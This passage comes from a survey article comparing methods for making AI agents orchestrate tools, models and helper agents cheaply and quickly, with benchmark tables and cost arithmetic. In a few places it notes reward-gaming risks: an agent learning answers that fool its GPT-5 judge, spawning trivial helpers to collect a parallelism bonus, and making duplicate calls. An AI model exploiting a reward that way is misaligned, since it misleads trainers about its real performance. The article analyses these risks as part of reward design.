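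| Orchestrator-8B | basic and models | 37.1 | 76.3 | 80.2 | 9.2 | 8.2 |

Orchestrator-8B scored slightly higher than GPT-5 with basic tools on all three tests, at less than a third of the cost and in less than half the time. The lead on τ²-Bench is doubtful because OpenAI reported 84.2% for GPT-5, a figure Su and colleagues couldn't reproduce.

GPT-5 without tools was cheaper still. With HLE and FRAMES weighted equally, Orchestrator-8B got about 12 more answers right per 100 tasks than GPT-5 alone, at an added cost of about 25 cents per extra right answer. GPT-5 with basic tools got about 10 more right than GPT-5 alone, at roughly $2.50 each. Orchestrator-8B is therefore much better value than GPT-5 with basic tools, but a user who values a right answer at 20 cents would still do better with GPT-5 alone.

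The rows for Qwen3-8B show that most of the accuracy came from access to larger models rather than from training. Access alone raised its HLE score from 4.7% to 30.6%. Training it to choose which models to call added another 6.5 points and cut the cost by two thirds.

Across the three tests, total calls fell from about 12 per task before training to about 8 after. Calls to GPT-5 fell much further, from 6.0 to 1.6. Local searches rose from 0.8 to 1.8, while web searches fell from 1.2 to 0.7. A method that counts calls, such as OTC-PO, would reward the agent for making about a third fewer calls but not for switching to cheaper tools.

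### Why GPT-5 did worse with more help

Adding other models to GPT-5's tools lowered its HLE score from 35.1% to 21.2%, which is below its score with no tools at all. Su and colleagues blame biases in how prompted models delegate. They gave GPT-5 and Qwen3-8B 300 HLE problems and four models to call, and told both to get the best results at the lowest cost. The longer conference version of *ToolOrchestra* gives the shares of calls:

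| Orchestrator | GPT-5 | GPT-5-mini | Qwen3-32B | Qwen2.5-Coder-32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, prompted | 32% | 66% | 0% | 2% |
| Qwen3-8B, prompted | 73% | 5% | 16% | 5% |
| Orchestrator-8B, trained | 33% | 33% | 27% | 6% |

GPT-5 almost always called itself or GPT-5-mini, a pattern Su and colleagues call self-enhancement bias. Qwen3-8B mostly called the strongest model available, whatever the price. (The paper's appendix swaps the labels for the two biases.) On this account, GPT-5 did badly because it handed GPT-5-mini hard problems that it would otherwise have worked through itself.

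That is probably part of the explanation, but the call counts don't fully support it. Across the three tests, the prompted GPT-5 made 2.7 calls to GPT-5 per task, more than Orchestrator-8B did. Orchestrator-8B also used GPT-5-mini regularly, and scored 37.1% on HLE. The difference must come partly from which parts of a problem the orchestrator sends to each model and how it uses the replies. An even spread of calls isn't inherently better, because if one model is the best value for every step, a good orchestrator will always choose it.

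Raising GPT-5's reasoning effort to high didn't help much, as it still scored only 22.1% on HLE. RestGPT, a separate prompting framework that Su and colleagues ran on GPT-5, also fell from 35.6% with basic tools to 21.6% with the full set.

But the drop may depend on the set-up. *SkillOrchestra* (2026) reran the comparison on FRAMES with what it describes as the same configuration, and the prompted GPT-5 scored 74.6% instead of 57.5%. Orchestrator-8B again scored 76.3%, so its lead shrank from 19 points to fewer than 2, or about 14 questions. It cost 23% less than GPT-5 ($92.70 against $120.40 for the whole test), which is still a useful saving but much smaller than in the original comparison.

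An agent trained with reinforcement learning can still send nearly all its calls to one model. *SkillOrchestra* also examined Router-R1, a small model trained to pass questions to larger ones, and found that it sent 98% of its calls to a single 70-billion-parameter model. When this happens during training, there are almost no other choices to compare, as with an agent that always searches. One way to force the agent to try other tools is to offer it a random subset on each task, as Su and colleagues did.

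### New models, new prices and stated preferences

Su and colleagues then replaced the models with others, among them Claude Opus 4.1, o3-mini and GPT-4o. Orchestrator-8B had only their descriptions to go on. (One of the "unseen" models, Gemma 3 27B, does appear in the list of training tools, though in a different role.)

| Orchestrator, with the new models | HLE | FRAMES | τ²-Bench | Cents | Minutes |
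|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 12.6 | 34.9 | 38.3 | 37.9 | 10.6 |
| GPT-5 | 16.4 | 54.8 | 44.8 | 81.3 | 14.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 17.8 | 53.6 | 43.4 | 102.4 | 19.5 |
| Orchestrator-8B | 22.0 | 73.8 | 48.8 | 34.8 | 8.2 |

The trained agent still did best at the lowest cost, so it hadn't just memorized which model names to call. But its HLE score fell by 15 points and its cost nearly quadrupled. Every other orchestrator's HLE score fell too, which suggests that the new set of models was worse value.

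The test with new prices is less informative. Using prices from DeepInfra, a hosting company absent from training, Orchestrator-8B scored within half a point of its earlier results on each test, at 7.5 cents per task. But the new prices can't have been very different, since GPT-5's cost as an orchestrator only fell from 17.8 to 17.5 cents. An agent that ignored prices could have produced the same result. A better test would make one model ten times more expensive and count how many calls move to other models.

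To test how well the agent follows user preferences, Su and colleagues added an instruction to each question and scored the attempts with the user's hidden weights. Orchestrator-8B scored 46.7 on HLE, compared with 40.2 for Claude Opus 4.1 and 34.6 for GPT-5, and it also led on the other two tests. Wrong answers again score 0, so part of the lead over GPT-5 reflects better accuracy. Additional calls to a favoured tool also raise the score, so it is a rough guide to whether the agent did what the user wanted.

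### Other limits of the comparison

Orchestrator-8B is the only orchestrator in the main table that was trained for this job. The conference version adds three trained systems, but none is a close rival. ToRL, which can only run code, scored 0.9% on HLE, and RouteLLM, which only chooses between a stronger and a weaker model, scored 7.2%. ToolLLaMA, a 7-billion-parameter model trained to call many kinds of software service, scored 18.8% with the full set of tools. The paper attributes ToolLLaMA's poor results to weak reasoning and trouble with long texts, so they are little evidence of how an equally capable rival would do with training for this job. Su and colleagues also don't report results for a version of their agent trained on correctness alone. Such training would probably have cut some of the untrained model's waste, as it did for the chart-reading agent in *OpenThinkIMG*, so the effect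 of the money and time terms remains uncertain.

GPT-5 judged many of the answers during training by comparing them with reference answers. This limits the judge's errors, but an agent trained against one judge can learn to give wrong answers that the judge accepts. GPT-5 was also one of the tools, and it may be more lenient toward answers in its own style.

According to the *ToolOrchestra* project page, the NVIDIA team also hasn't trained an orchestrator larger than 8 billion parameters or tested the agent on writing software or operating websites. The models and prices date from 2025. In *SkillOrchestra*, two newer models, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, scored 77.9% and 78.9% on FRAMES as orchestrators with prompting alone, slightly more than Orchestrator-8B. They cost $758 and $1,729, compared with $93 for Orchestrator-8B. In this comparison, training still lowered the cost but no longer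 gave an advantage in accuracy. The savings also have to cover the training run, which used 16 NVIDIA H100 processors.

*SkillOrchestra*'s method beat all of these, scoring 84.3% for $72.70, without retraining the orchestrator. It gave the same 8-billion-parameter starting model a handbook, compiled from earlier attempts, that records how well each model performs each skill and what it costs. This is strong evidence that a small orchestrator mainly lacks information about the models it can call. Orchestrator-8B has only a short description of each one and whatever it learned in training.

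### E3-Orch, which compares decisions from the same starting point

Orchestrator-8B gets one reward for an attempt of up to 50 turns, so a later mistake also lowers the reward for an earlier, sensible choice of model. *E3-ORCH* (Liu, Luo and colleagues, 2026) addresses this problem. Its orchestrator, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, sets one intermediate goal at a time. It splits the goal into subtasks, assigns each to another model and runs independent subtasks in parallel. It then reads the results and sets the next goal.

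The training program first runs several complete attempts at a task. It then returns to a decision partway through one of them, keeps everything before that point, and has the orchestrator decide again and continue to the end. Repeating this produces a tree of attempts that shows how different decisions turn out from the same point, which separate attempts rarely do.

Each decision earns three scores:

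- **Performance.** This depends on how many of the endings that follow from the decision are right, with an allowance for small numbers. A decision with one right ending out of one scores 0.83, and a decision with four out of four scores 0.996.
- **Cost.** The program compares what followed from the decision with what followed from the alternatives at the same point. Cheaper than average is positive.
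- **Completeness.** A decision scores 1 if the goal or plan is in the right form and the program can carry it out, and 0 otherwise.

The performance score barely separates a fairly good decision from an excellent one, because it measures confidence that a decision beats one that never works. Two right endings out of four give a score of 0.92, which is higher than the score for one out of one and not much lower than for four out of four.

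Unlike ToolOrchestra, E3-Orch gives credit for low cost even when the answer is wrong. A decision that leads to a quick failure can earn a positive cost score, which only its lower performance score offsets. Like *GDPO*, E3-Orch normalizes the scores separately before adding them.

Liu and colleagues tested variants of the method with Qwen2.5 models doing the subtasks. The table gives the average score, then the thousands of tokens that those models wrote per task, weighted by price:

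| Version | Mathematics | Household tasks and shopping | Research questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full E3-Orch | 52.3 / 6.2 | 66.5 / 3.3 | 14.2 / 10.4 |
| No cost score | 50.6 / 11.3 | 65.1 / 5.7 | 13.5 / 12.9 |
| Scores added before normalizing | 50.5 / 7.2 | 64.5 / 3.5 | 12.9 / 10.9 |
| Separate attempts, no tree | 48.8 / 7.8 | 62.3 / 4.4 | 10.0 / 11.8 |

The second row shows the effect of removing the cost score, a comparison missing from *ToolOrchestra*. Without that score, the agent used between 24% and 82% more tokens and was slightly less accurate, so including it did not hurt accuracy. The third row is relevant to the case for Metis, whose developers never tested a combined reward. Here, adding the scores first lowered accuracy by 1.3 to 2.0 points and saved nothing.

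E3-Orch beat the best rival on each of seven tests, by 0.7 to 3.8 points. When GPT-5-mini did the subtasks, E3-Orch scored 45.7% on GAIA, against 43.1% for the runner-up, and 26.2% on HLE, against 24.1%. The comparison is fairer than ToolOrchestra's because every rival with an orchestrator used the same starting model and training settings, though Orchestrator-8B wasn't among them. Liu and colleagues also report 1.16 to 1.59 times as much performance per token as the best rival. That figure leaves out the tokens the orchestrator writes and all those the models read, which can make up a large part of the bill.

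The orchestrator also learned to choose differently by task. During training, the share of calls it sent to the cheaper of its two helpers rose from 59% to 75% on a mathematics test and fell from 55% to 32% on household tasks. But it had a much narrower choice than Orchestrator-8B. In the configuration that Liu and colleagues publish, both helpers are the same 7-billion-parameter model, and the only difference is that the "stronger" one can handle twice as much text.

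### ATLAS, with no training and no reward

Qin, Cao and Xie (2026), in *ATLAS*, return to prompting and use no reward. Their orchestrator, Claude Sonnet 4.6, has a single tool, which calls another copy of a model to solve the whole problem from scratch. After each reply, the orchestrator compares the solutions and either requests another or writes the final answer. It is instructed, in effect, to make another call only if the new information would justify it, and to give agreement more weight when solvers reach the same answer by different methods.

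In the basic version, every solver is Sonnet 4.6, and the orchestrator can make up to eight calls. ATLAS-MM lets the orchestrator choose among the small Haiku, the mid-sized Sonnet and the large Opus, and make up to 20 calls. The table gives accuracy and cost in dollars per question, but Qin and colleagues give no cost for the single attempt.

| Method | HLE-Verified | LiveCodeBench | GPQA-Diamond | BabyVision |
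|---|---|---|---|---|
| One attempt by Sonnet | 48.0 | 77.1 | 83.3 | 19.6 |
| Always eight, then choose | 58.0 / $3.71 | 81.1 / $1.51 | 77.2 / $0.97 | 23.2 / $0.56 |
| ATLAS | 56.0 / $1.59 | 82.3 / $0.53 | 85.9 / $0.35 | 23.7 / $0.27 |
| ATLAS-MM | 60.0 / $1.54 | 85.6 / $0.69 | 88.4 / $0.39 | 24.0 / $0.43 |

Letting the orchestrator decide when to stop cut the cost by more than half compared with always making eight calls, and accuracy was higher on three of the four tests. Letting it choose between models helped less. ATLAS-MM answered between one and six more questions correctly per test than ATLAS, and some of that gain might be because it could make more calls. All three of its models come from Anthropic, so the experiment also can't show whether Sonnet would favour Anthropic models over better-value ones from other companies.

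These results weaken the claim that prompted models can't orchestrate, at least for the decision to try again or stop, but they are less encouraging about small orchestrators. When Haiku orchestrated Sonnet solvers, accuracy on GPQA-Diamond was 82.8%, a little worse than one attempt by Sonnet. With Opus as the orchestrator, it was 86.9%. On HLE-Verified, the Opus version also cost less, at $1.50 per question against $1.83 for the Haiku version. An orchestrator that has to judge between conflicting solutions must be capable enough to tell which one is right, and a model with a higher price per token can cost less overall if it leads to fewer calls.

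Qin and colleagues didn't compare ATLAS with Orchestrator-8B, and the two systems' HLE scores come from different versions of the test. Qin and colleagues also didn't train an orchestrator on ATLAS's recorded decisions, which they leave to future work.

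## Kimi K2.5, a lead agent trained to run helpers in parallel

ATLAS waits for each solution before it requests the next, so a user whose question takes four attempts waits for all four in turn. An orchestrator can start independent pieces of work at the same time, which shortens the wait but doesn't reduce the total work.

### Waiting time and total work

Suppose a task consists of three independent jobs that take 10, 6 and 4 steps. One agent doing them in sequence takes 20 steps. Three agents working in parallel also take 20 steps in total, but they finish when the longest job does, so the latency, which is the time the user waits for the result, falls from 20 steps to 10.

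Latency and total work can also move in opposite directions. If two agents share the 10-step job, each might need 6 steps because both have to read the same background. The wait then falls to 6 steps, and the total work rises to 22. Whether that is a good trade depends on what the user's time is worth. If extra helpers add 10 dollars to the bill and save 35 minutes, they are worth using when an hour of waiting costs the user more than about 17 dollars.

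The cost of a task depends on how much text the agents reread as well as on how many steps they take. Suppose each step adds a web page of 2,500 tokens. A single agent rereads about 475,000 tokens over the 20 steps, while three agents with separate, shorter texts reread about 165,000. Splitting a task can therefore save money as well as time, as long as the helpers don't repeat each other's work and there are no more of them than the task needs.

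ToolOrchestra reduces waiting time with a time term in its reward, and a limit on steps encourages an agent to make more calls in each step. Moonshot AI, a Chinese company, instead trained Kimi K2.5 to divide tasks among helpers that run in parallel.

### Training the lead agent while its helpers stay frozen

Moonshot's technical report *Kimi K2.5* (2026) describes the training of K2.5, an open model with about a trillion parameters, 32 billion of them active for each token. In a mode called Agent Swarm, K2.5 works as a lead agent. Besides the usual tools for searching, browsing and running code, it has one tool that creates a helper with a name and a written role, and another that gives a helper a task. Each helper works in its own context and sends back a single message when it finishes.

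In an example from Moonshot AI's *Kimi Introduces Agent Swarm*, a user wants the top three YouTube creators in each of 100 niches. The lead agent researches and defines the niches, then creates 100 helpers to search them in parallel.

Moonshot's training method, parallel-agent reinforcement learning (PARL), updates only the lead agent. The helpers are fixed copies of models saved earlier in training. PARL treats a helper's message as an observation, much as Search-R1 treats a page from its search engine. To save computation, Moonshot starts with small helpers and moves to larger ones later.

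Training the helpers as well would make it even harder to tell which decisions deserved the reward. Freezing them prevents the update from reinforcing a bad helper's mistakes, but the lead agent can still divide a task sensibly and lose its reward because one helper got a fact wrong. Comparing several decisions from the same starting point, as E3-Orch does, would help with this, but Moonshot doesn't describe doing so.

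### Two ways to go wrong

The lead agent may learn to do everything itself, a failure that Moonshot calls serial collapse. This can easily happen because an untrained lead agent probably writes poor instructions, so its early attempts with helpers turn out worse than its attempts alone. Training then discourages using helpers, much as it discourages using tools in call-count collapse.

A bonus for creating helpers counters this but invites the opposite failure, spurious parallelism, in which the agent creates many helpers with no sensible division of the task. Moonshot's reward therefore has three parts:

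$$r = \lambda_1\, r_{\text{parallel}} + \lambda_2\, r_{\text{finish}} + r_{\text{perf}}.$$

The first part rewards creating helpers, the second rewards the share of assigned subtasks that the helpers finish, and the third scores the final result. Moonshot gradually reduces $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$ to zero, so by the end of training the reward depends only on the final result.

Moonshot doesn't publish the weights or the exact form of the first score. For illustration, suppose both weights start at 0.2 and the first score is 1 whenever the agent runs several helpers at once:

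| Attempt | Result | Reward early in training | Reward at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Works alone | wrong | 0 | 0 |
| Ten helpers, none finishes | wrong | 0.2 | 0 |
| Ten helpers with trivial subtasks, all finish | wrong | 0.4 | 0 |
| Works alone | right | 1.0 | 1 |
| Three useful helpers, all finish | right | 1.4 | 1 |

The finishing score withholds part of the bonus when helpers get impossible tasks, but not when they get trivial ones, which are the easiest to finish. Early in training, an agent that can't yet solve a task would still earn more by handing out trivial work than by trying alone. This incentive disappears only as the bonus weights fade.

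Like Dr. GRPO, the training algorithm doesn't divide by the standard deviation, so the bonuses lose their influence as the two weights shrink, even in groups where every attempt fails.

### Counting only the longest helper

Moonshot also limits how many steps an attempt may take, in training and in testing, but counts them in an unusual way. It divides an attempt into stages. In each stage the lead agent acts, usually for one step, and may start a group of helpers. The stage lasts as long as its slowest helper, so the number of critical steps is

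$$\text{CriticalSteps} = \sum_{t=1}^{T}\Big(S_{\text{main}}^{(t)} + \max_i S_{\text{sub},i}^{(t)}\Big),$$

where $S_{\text{main}}^{(t)}$ is the lead agent's steps in stage $t$ and $S_{\text{sub},i}^{(t)}$ is the number of steps that helper $i$ takes. Here are several plans for the three jobs of 10, 6 and 4 steps, if the lead agent needs one step to start any helpers and one to write the answer:

| Plan | Total steps | Critical steps |
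|---|---|---|
| Lead agent works alone | 21 | 21 |
| Three helpers | 22 | 12 |
| Four helpers, two of them sharing the longest job | 24 | 8 |
| Three useful helpers and seven useless ones that take 10 steps each | 92 | 12 |

Under a limit of 15 critical steps, the lead agent can't finish the task alone but can with three helpers, so the score for the final result favours using helpers even without a bonus. Counting critical steps also favours dividing the work evenly, because a stage with one 100-step helper and nine 10-step helpers counts as 100 steps.

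Moonshot argues, correctly, that creating too many subtasks brings little benefit under this measure, but it also brings no penalty. The seven useless helpers in the last row quadruple the total work and leave the critical steps unchanged, so training discourages an agent's habit of creating them only if they lead to wrong answers.

The training tasks also encourage the agent to use helpers. Moonshot wrote prompts that call for searching many independent sources, following several lines of reasoning, reading long documents or downloading many files, and made the tasks hard to finish in sequence within the limits. The prompts don't tell the agent to use helpers. Accuracy and the average number of helpers working at once both rose steadily during training. Moonshot says the agent learns whether to work in parallel as well as how, but tasks built to favour helpers can't teach it much about when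 to do without them.

### Accuracy and time saved

Moonshot compared Agent Swarm with K2.5 working alone on BrowseComp, WideSearch and an in-house test. BrowseComp tests web research. WideSearch requires collecting large sets of facts, and its scores are F1 over individual items. The in-house test includes jobs such as reading more than 100 documents or writing more than 100,000 words.

| Test | K2.5 alone | K2.5 with helpers | Claude Opus 4.5 |
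|---|---|---|---|
| BrowseComp | 60.6 | 78.4 | 37.0 |
| WideSearch | 72.7 | 79.0 | 76.2 |
| In-house test | 41.6 | 58.3 | 45.8 |

K2.5's limit of 256,000 tokens of text explains most of the 17.8-point gain on BrowseComp, because an attempt by the single agent that exceeded the limit counted as a failure. When the program cleared the single agent's history each time it grew too long, the agent scored 74.9%, only 3.5 points below the version with helpers. Helpers also prevent the overflow, since each keeps its own search results and passes on only its findings. The single agent's history was not cleared on WideSearch, so part of the gain there may have the same cause.

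The comparison also doesn't isolate the effect of training, since Moonshot gives no result for an untrained lead agent with the same helpers. That baseline would be useful because in ToolOrchestra, access to other models raised accuracy much more than training did. Moonshot's written instructions to the lead agent also encourage parallel work. In the description of the tool that assigns tasks, Moonshot advises launching several agents at once "whenever possible".

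One of Moonshot's examples shows how much such instructions can matter. A user asks for a web page about 24 hours of video-game footage in 32 files, and the lead agent creates 32 helpers. In its reasoning, it cites a file of instructions to use parallel helpers for large videos. Later it creates nine more helpers to extract short clips. In the one assignment that Moonshot prints, the lead agent has already written the editing command for the helper to run, and it could probably have run all nine commands itself in a single script.

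The evidence on speed is more favourable. Moonshot measured how long the single agent and the swarm took to reach a given score on WideSearch. The single agent took three times as long as the swarm to reach 30%, and about 4.5 times as long to reach 70%. Between those two targets, the single agent's time rose from 1.8 to more than 7 on Moonshot's relative scale, while the swarm's rose from about 0.6 to 1.6.

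The speedups of 3 to 4.5 times may refer to critical steps rather than measured time. Moonshot AI's launch announcement, *Kimi K2.5*, gives the same factors for a reduction in critical steps, which "translates" into a shorter wait. A step can be a quick search or a long piece of writing, so the time saved may not be proportional to the reduction in steps. The announcement also mentions an 80% cut in running time in internal tests, which would make the swarm five times as fast, but it doesn't name the tasks.

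### The missing bill

Moonshot doesn't publish how many tokens the lead agent and its helpers use in total, or what a task costs. The announcement gives only upper limits of 100 helpers and 1,500 tool calls. At one cent per search, 1,500 searches would cost $15, before any charge for tokens. Moonshot warns on its help page, *Agent Swarm*, that swarm tasks use "significantly more credits" than ordinary agent tasks, so users evidently pay more for the shorter wait.

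Without these totals, we can't tell how much of the accuracy comes from dividing the work well and how much from doing more of it. Chroma, a search software company, describes another multi-agent system that beat a single Claude Opus 4 agent by 90% on research tasks, where token use explained 80% of the variation in performance. A fair test of Agent Swarm would give the single agent as many tokens as the lead agent and its helpers use together.

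K2.5's wider training includes a method called Toggle that encourages the model to use fewer tokens. Toggle alternates between phases with and without a limit on response length, and enforces the limit only on problems the model already solves often enough. On an earlier model, K2 Thinking, it cut output by 25% to 30% with little loss of accuracy. But PARL's reward has no term for the helpers' combined output.

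### Later Kimi models

Moonshot kept the method for K2.6, released in April 2026. According to Moonshot AI's *Agent Swarm Capabilities*, PARL lets the model use up to 300 helpers and 4,000 steps, though Moonshot hasn't explained how the training changed. Claw Times, a technology news site, reports that the K2.6 swarm scored 86.3% on BrowseComp.

It is less certain whether Kimi K3, released in July 2026, was trained with PARL. By August, the Agent Swarm help page named K3 as the model behind the swarm and still described PARL as the training method. But the page also repeated the factor of 4.5 from K2.5, so some of its text may be old. Neither the launch announcement, Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* (2026), nor the abstract of the technical report, *Kimi K3* (2026), mentions PARL. The abstract describes reinforcement learning across general, agentic and coding tasks at several levels of effort.

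K3's results also weaken the case for using helpers to raise accuracy. K3 can hold a million tokens in context and scored 90.4% on BrowseComp without clearing or condensing its history. Moonshot mentions no helpers in that test. With condensing, K3 scored 91.2%, at a cost of $2.03 per question according to *Kimi K3*, arxiviq's summary of the technical report. K3 is much larger than K2.6, so their scores aren't a direct comparison of working with and without helpers, but a single agent with a large enough context window can evidently do very well on such questions. When one agent is accurate enough, the main reason to use helpers is to get the answer sooner.

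### SWE-grep, trained to search code in four turns

Cognition, a company that makes coding agents, trained a model called SWE-grep mainly for speed. In *Introducing SWE-grep and SWE-grep-mini*, Pan, Baronio and colleagues (2025) report that the company's agents often spent more than 60% of their first turn finding the relevant code. SWE-grep does this search for the main agent and returns a list of files and line ranges. It can make up to eight calls at once to search text, look up file names and read files. It has at most four turns, three to search and one to answer, whereas an agent's search typically takes 10 to 20.

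The reward compares SWE-grep's list with the correct files and lines. It averages two scores, one for files and one for lines, each of which combines precision $P$, the share of the returned items that are relevant, with recall $R$, the share of the relevant items that it found. With the weight that Pan and colleagues give for this measure, each score is

$$F_{0.5} = \frac{1.25\,P R}{0.25\,P + R}.$$

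If five files are relevant, returning three of them and nothing else scores 0.88, while returning all five along with five irrelevant files scores 0.56. Precision counts for more because Pan and colleagues found that irrelevant code harmed the main agent more than missing code did, since the main agent can usually find missing code with a few more searches.

The reward doesn't depend on time or the number of calls. The limit on turns makes SWE-grep fast, and within that limit it learned to make more calls without any bonus for doing so. Raising the maximum from four to eight calls per turn cut the number of turns from six to four with no loss of performance. If the last turn is for the answer and the agent uses every call it has, the total rises from 20 to 24 calls, although Pan and colleagues describe the change as needing fewer. As with Moonshot's critical steps, this shortens the wait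 but may increase the total work.

A form of spurious parallelism also appeared in SWE-grep's training. Small models soon made the maximum number of calls in every turn, some of them duplicates. Pan and colleagues scaled each attempt's advantage according to its average number of calls per turn, so that the model would first learn to use a few calls well. They also stopped any attempt with a badly formatted call and gave it a reward of zero.

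Pan and colleagues report that SWE-grep and a smaller version, SWE-grep-mini, matched or beat frontier models at finding code in an order of magnitude less time. They aim to keep the wait to five seconds or less. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 used SWE-grep as a helper on a sample of difficult programming tasks, it completed as many tasks in significantly less time than it did alone.

Training accounts for only part of this speed. Cognition also made the search tools faster and ran the models on hardware from Cerebras, which specializes in fast processing. SWE-grep generates more than 650 tokens per second on that hardware and SWE-grep-mini more than 2,800, compared with 140 for Claude Haiku 4.5, the fastest rival tested. The test also allowed every model four turns of up to eight calls each, a format that Cognition had trained its own models to use. The questions came from Cognition's internal data.

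Ignoring total work is a smaller risk for SWE-grep than for Agent Swarm. A needless text search through a folder of code takes very little computing power, whereas a needless helper in Agent Swarm is another language model that can make up to 100 tool calls on BrowseComp.

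## Fixed pipelines, prompts and controllers that need no training of the agent

SWE-grep is fast partly because Cognition set limits by hand on its turns and calls. Developers can also try to manage an agent's resource use with hand-designed controls alone, without changing the model's weights.

### Pipelines that call a larger model when needed

A fixed pipeline can send each task to a small model, check the result and pass only the failures to a large one. The earlier small model succeeds 60% of the time for 1 cent, and the large one succeeds 80% of the time for 8 cents. If the check is free and perfect, and the large model solves half of the small one's failures, the pipeline solves 80% of tasks for an average of 4.2 cents. If a right answer is worth 20 cents, the average profit is 11.8 cents, compared with 11 for the small model alone and 8 for the large one.

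The benefit depends on the check finding the failures. If the pipeline forwarded a random 40% of tasks instead, it would solve 68% of all tasks and the profit would fall to 9.4 cents, less than the small model makes alone.

Nambiar (2026), in *Matching a Frontier Model at 7% of the Inference Cost*, used a banking benchmark and adapted the instructions to each model, because the same prompt can make different models fail in different ways. One configuration also sent difficult situations to a larger model. The method needs a way to tell successful runs from failed ones. The 7% figure includes the cost of running the models but not developer time. If a run on the frontier model costs a dollar, the method saves 93 cents per task, so it takes about 10,750 tasks to recover $10,000 of developer time.

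A pipeline can also switch models partway through a task. In *How to cut the cost of running AI agents*, Mane (2026) divides work among three tiers of models and cites data from the company Vantage in which input accounts for about 85% of a typical session's cost. A cheaper model therefore saves money on everything it rereads as well as on what it writes.

The software company Workloft tested how much of that saving it could safely achieve. In *The handoff that saved 3%, not 30%*, Alfred and Bob (2026) replayed the records of 20 agent jobs that had cost $109 on an expensive model. Their rule switched to a cheaper model once the agent seemed to have finished planning, and switched back if the agent opened a new file, started a sub-task, hit an error or reasoned at length. The rule saved only 2.5% to 3.6%. Running every step after the first switch on the cheaper model would have saved 43% to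 62%, but 38% of those steps showed at least one sign of difficulty, and every job had a hard step well after the switch.

The replay used recorded steps, so it doesn't show whether the cheaper model would have failed on the hard ones. A less cautious rule might save more without losing accuracy. *Switchcraft* (Agarwal, Namyar and colleagues, 2026) uses a more specialized router, built for agents' tool calls rather than for chat.

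### A budget shown in the prompt

A simpler method leaves every decision to the agent and tells it how many tool calls it has left. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Budget-Aware Tool Use Enables Effective Agent Scaling*, call their version Budget Tracker. The agent first gets brief advice on how to behave when its budget is large or small. The program then adds a line after each tool result with the number of calls used and remaining, and it stops the agent when the budget runs out.

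They tested it with Gemini models on BrowseComp's web-research questions, on 114 retail tasks from τ²-Bench, and on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming tasks. The table gives the percentage of tasks solved, then the cost per task in cents. The BrowseComp limits apply separately to searching and to opening pages.

| Test | Call limit | Without display | With display |
|---|---|---|---|
| BrowseComp | 10 | 10.3 / 5.2 | 12.8 / 6.8 |
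| BrowseComp | 100 | 12.6 / 9.9 | 14.6 / – |
| τ²-Bench, retail | 10 | 47.8 / 2.6 | 55.5 / 2.7 |
| τ²-Bench, retail | 50 | 59.0 / 2.9 | 63.2 / 3.0 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 50 | 36.8 / 18.5 | 55.4 / 18.9 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 70 | 63.0 / 21.6 | 70.0 / 23.3 |

The display raised the success rate in every row but never lowered the cost at the same limit, so it saves money only if the developer also lowers the limit. On BrowseComp, an agent with the display and a limit of 10 matched one with no display and a limit of 100, and cost 31% less.

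The largest gain, 18.6 points, came on programming with a limit of 50 calls. The agent without the display averaged 46 calls there, so many attempts must have ended at or near the limit, some of them unfinished. An agent that can see how close it is to the limit has a chance to finish in time. On BrowseComp, the agent without the display stopped too early instead. It averaged only 14 searches with a limit of 100, and it often stopped because it concluded that it had enough information or was stuck.

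These results are much better than those of the 9-billion-parameter model in *CARE-PO*, which lost accuracy when its prompt included a budget. The Gemini models are probably stronger, and they were given a running count as well as a total.

Liu and colleagues also built a fuller system, BATS, which plans according to the remaining budget and checks each proposed answer. If the check fails, the agent continues its current line of inquiry or starts a different one. With Gemini 2.5 Pro and a limit of 100, BATS scored 24.6% on BrowseComp, nearly twice the plain agent's 12.6%. Part of that gain comes from making new attempts until the budget runs out. When BATS stopped at the first answer that passed its check, it scored 18.7%.

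### A controller that scores each next step

Another option takes the decision away from the agent's own reasoning. Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Utility-Guided Orchestration for Cost-Efficient Tool-Augmented LLM Services*, add a controller that chooses at each step whether to answer, retrieve text, call another tool, verify or stop. It gives each possible action $a$ in the current state $s$ a score,

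$$U(a \mid s) = \text{Gain} - \lambda_1\,\text{StepCost} - \lambda_2\,\text{Uncertainty} - \lambda_3\,\text{Redundancy},$$

and takes the action with the highest one. Suppose all three weights are 0.5, and the agent considers repeating a search with a gain of 0.3, a step cost of 0.4, no uncertainty and a redundancy of 0.8. The search scores 0.3 − 0.2 − 0.4 = −0.3, so the controller prefers any action with a higher score, such as answering. A developer can make the agent more economical by raising $\lambda_1$.

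This resembles the rule for when a call is worth making, but the estimates of gain and uncertainty come from asking the language model. Liu and colleagues tested the controller on 200 HotpotQA questions, with the same model and search index for every method:

| Method | F1 | Tokens per question |
|---|---|---|
| Answer directly | 7.2 | 93 |
| Pipeline, one search | 16.3 | 451 |
| Pipeline, two searches | 17.0 | 514 |
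| Pipeline, search and verify | 6.3 | 1,041 |
| Prompted agent (ReAct) | 26.6 | 547 |
| Controller | 23.6 | 1,294 |
| Controller that also detects reworded repeats | 23.7 | 1,157 |

The prompted agent beat the controller and used less than half as many tokens. The paper's advertised saving of 10.6% is the difference between two versions of the controller, shown in the last two rows. Asking the model to score its options probably uses many of the controller's extra tokens.

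The estimates also contained little information. The correlation between the estimated gain and the final F1 was 0.15, and for uncertainty it was 0.01. The controller did use the gain estimate, since it rarely continued when the estimate was low and usually did when it was high, but a sensible formula can't make good decisions from such poor inputs. (The pipeline with verification scored below answering directly, which suggests a fault in that step rather than a general weakness of pipelines.)

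### Calibrate-Then-Act, which supplies better estimates

Ding, Tomlin and Durrett (2026), in *Calibrate-Then-Act*, improve the estimates and let the agent do the weighing. In their question-answering test, retrieving text multiplies the reward for a right answer by a discount $\gamma$. The agent should therefore retrieve when

$$\gamma\,p_1 \ge p_0,$$

where $p_0$ and $p_1$ are again its chances of being right without and with the retrieved text. If retrieval would raise the chance from 30% to 60%, it pays when $\gamma$ is at least 0.5.

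To estimate $p_0$, they prompt the model for its confidence and correct that figure using questions with known answers. If the model is right on only a quarter of the questions where its stated confidence is 90%, the corrected estimate is 25%. On PopQA, a set of questions about mostly obscure subjects, this correction cut the average gap between estimated and actual accuracy from 62 percentage points to 3. They then include the corrected estimate in the agent's prompt.

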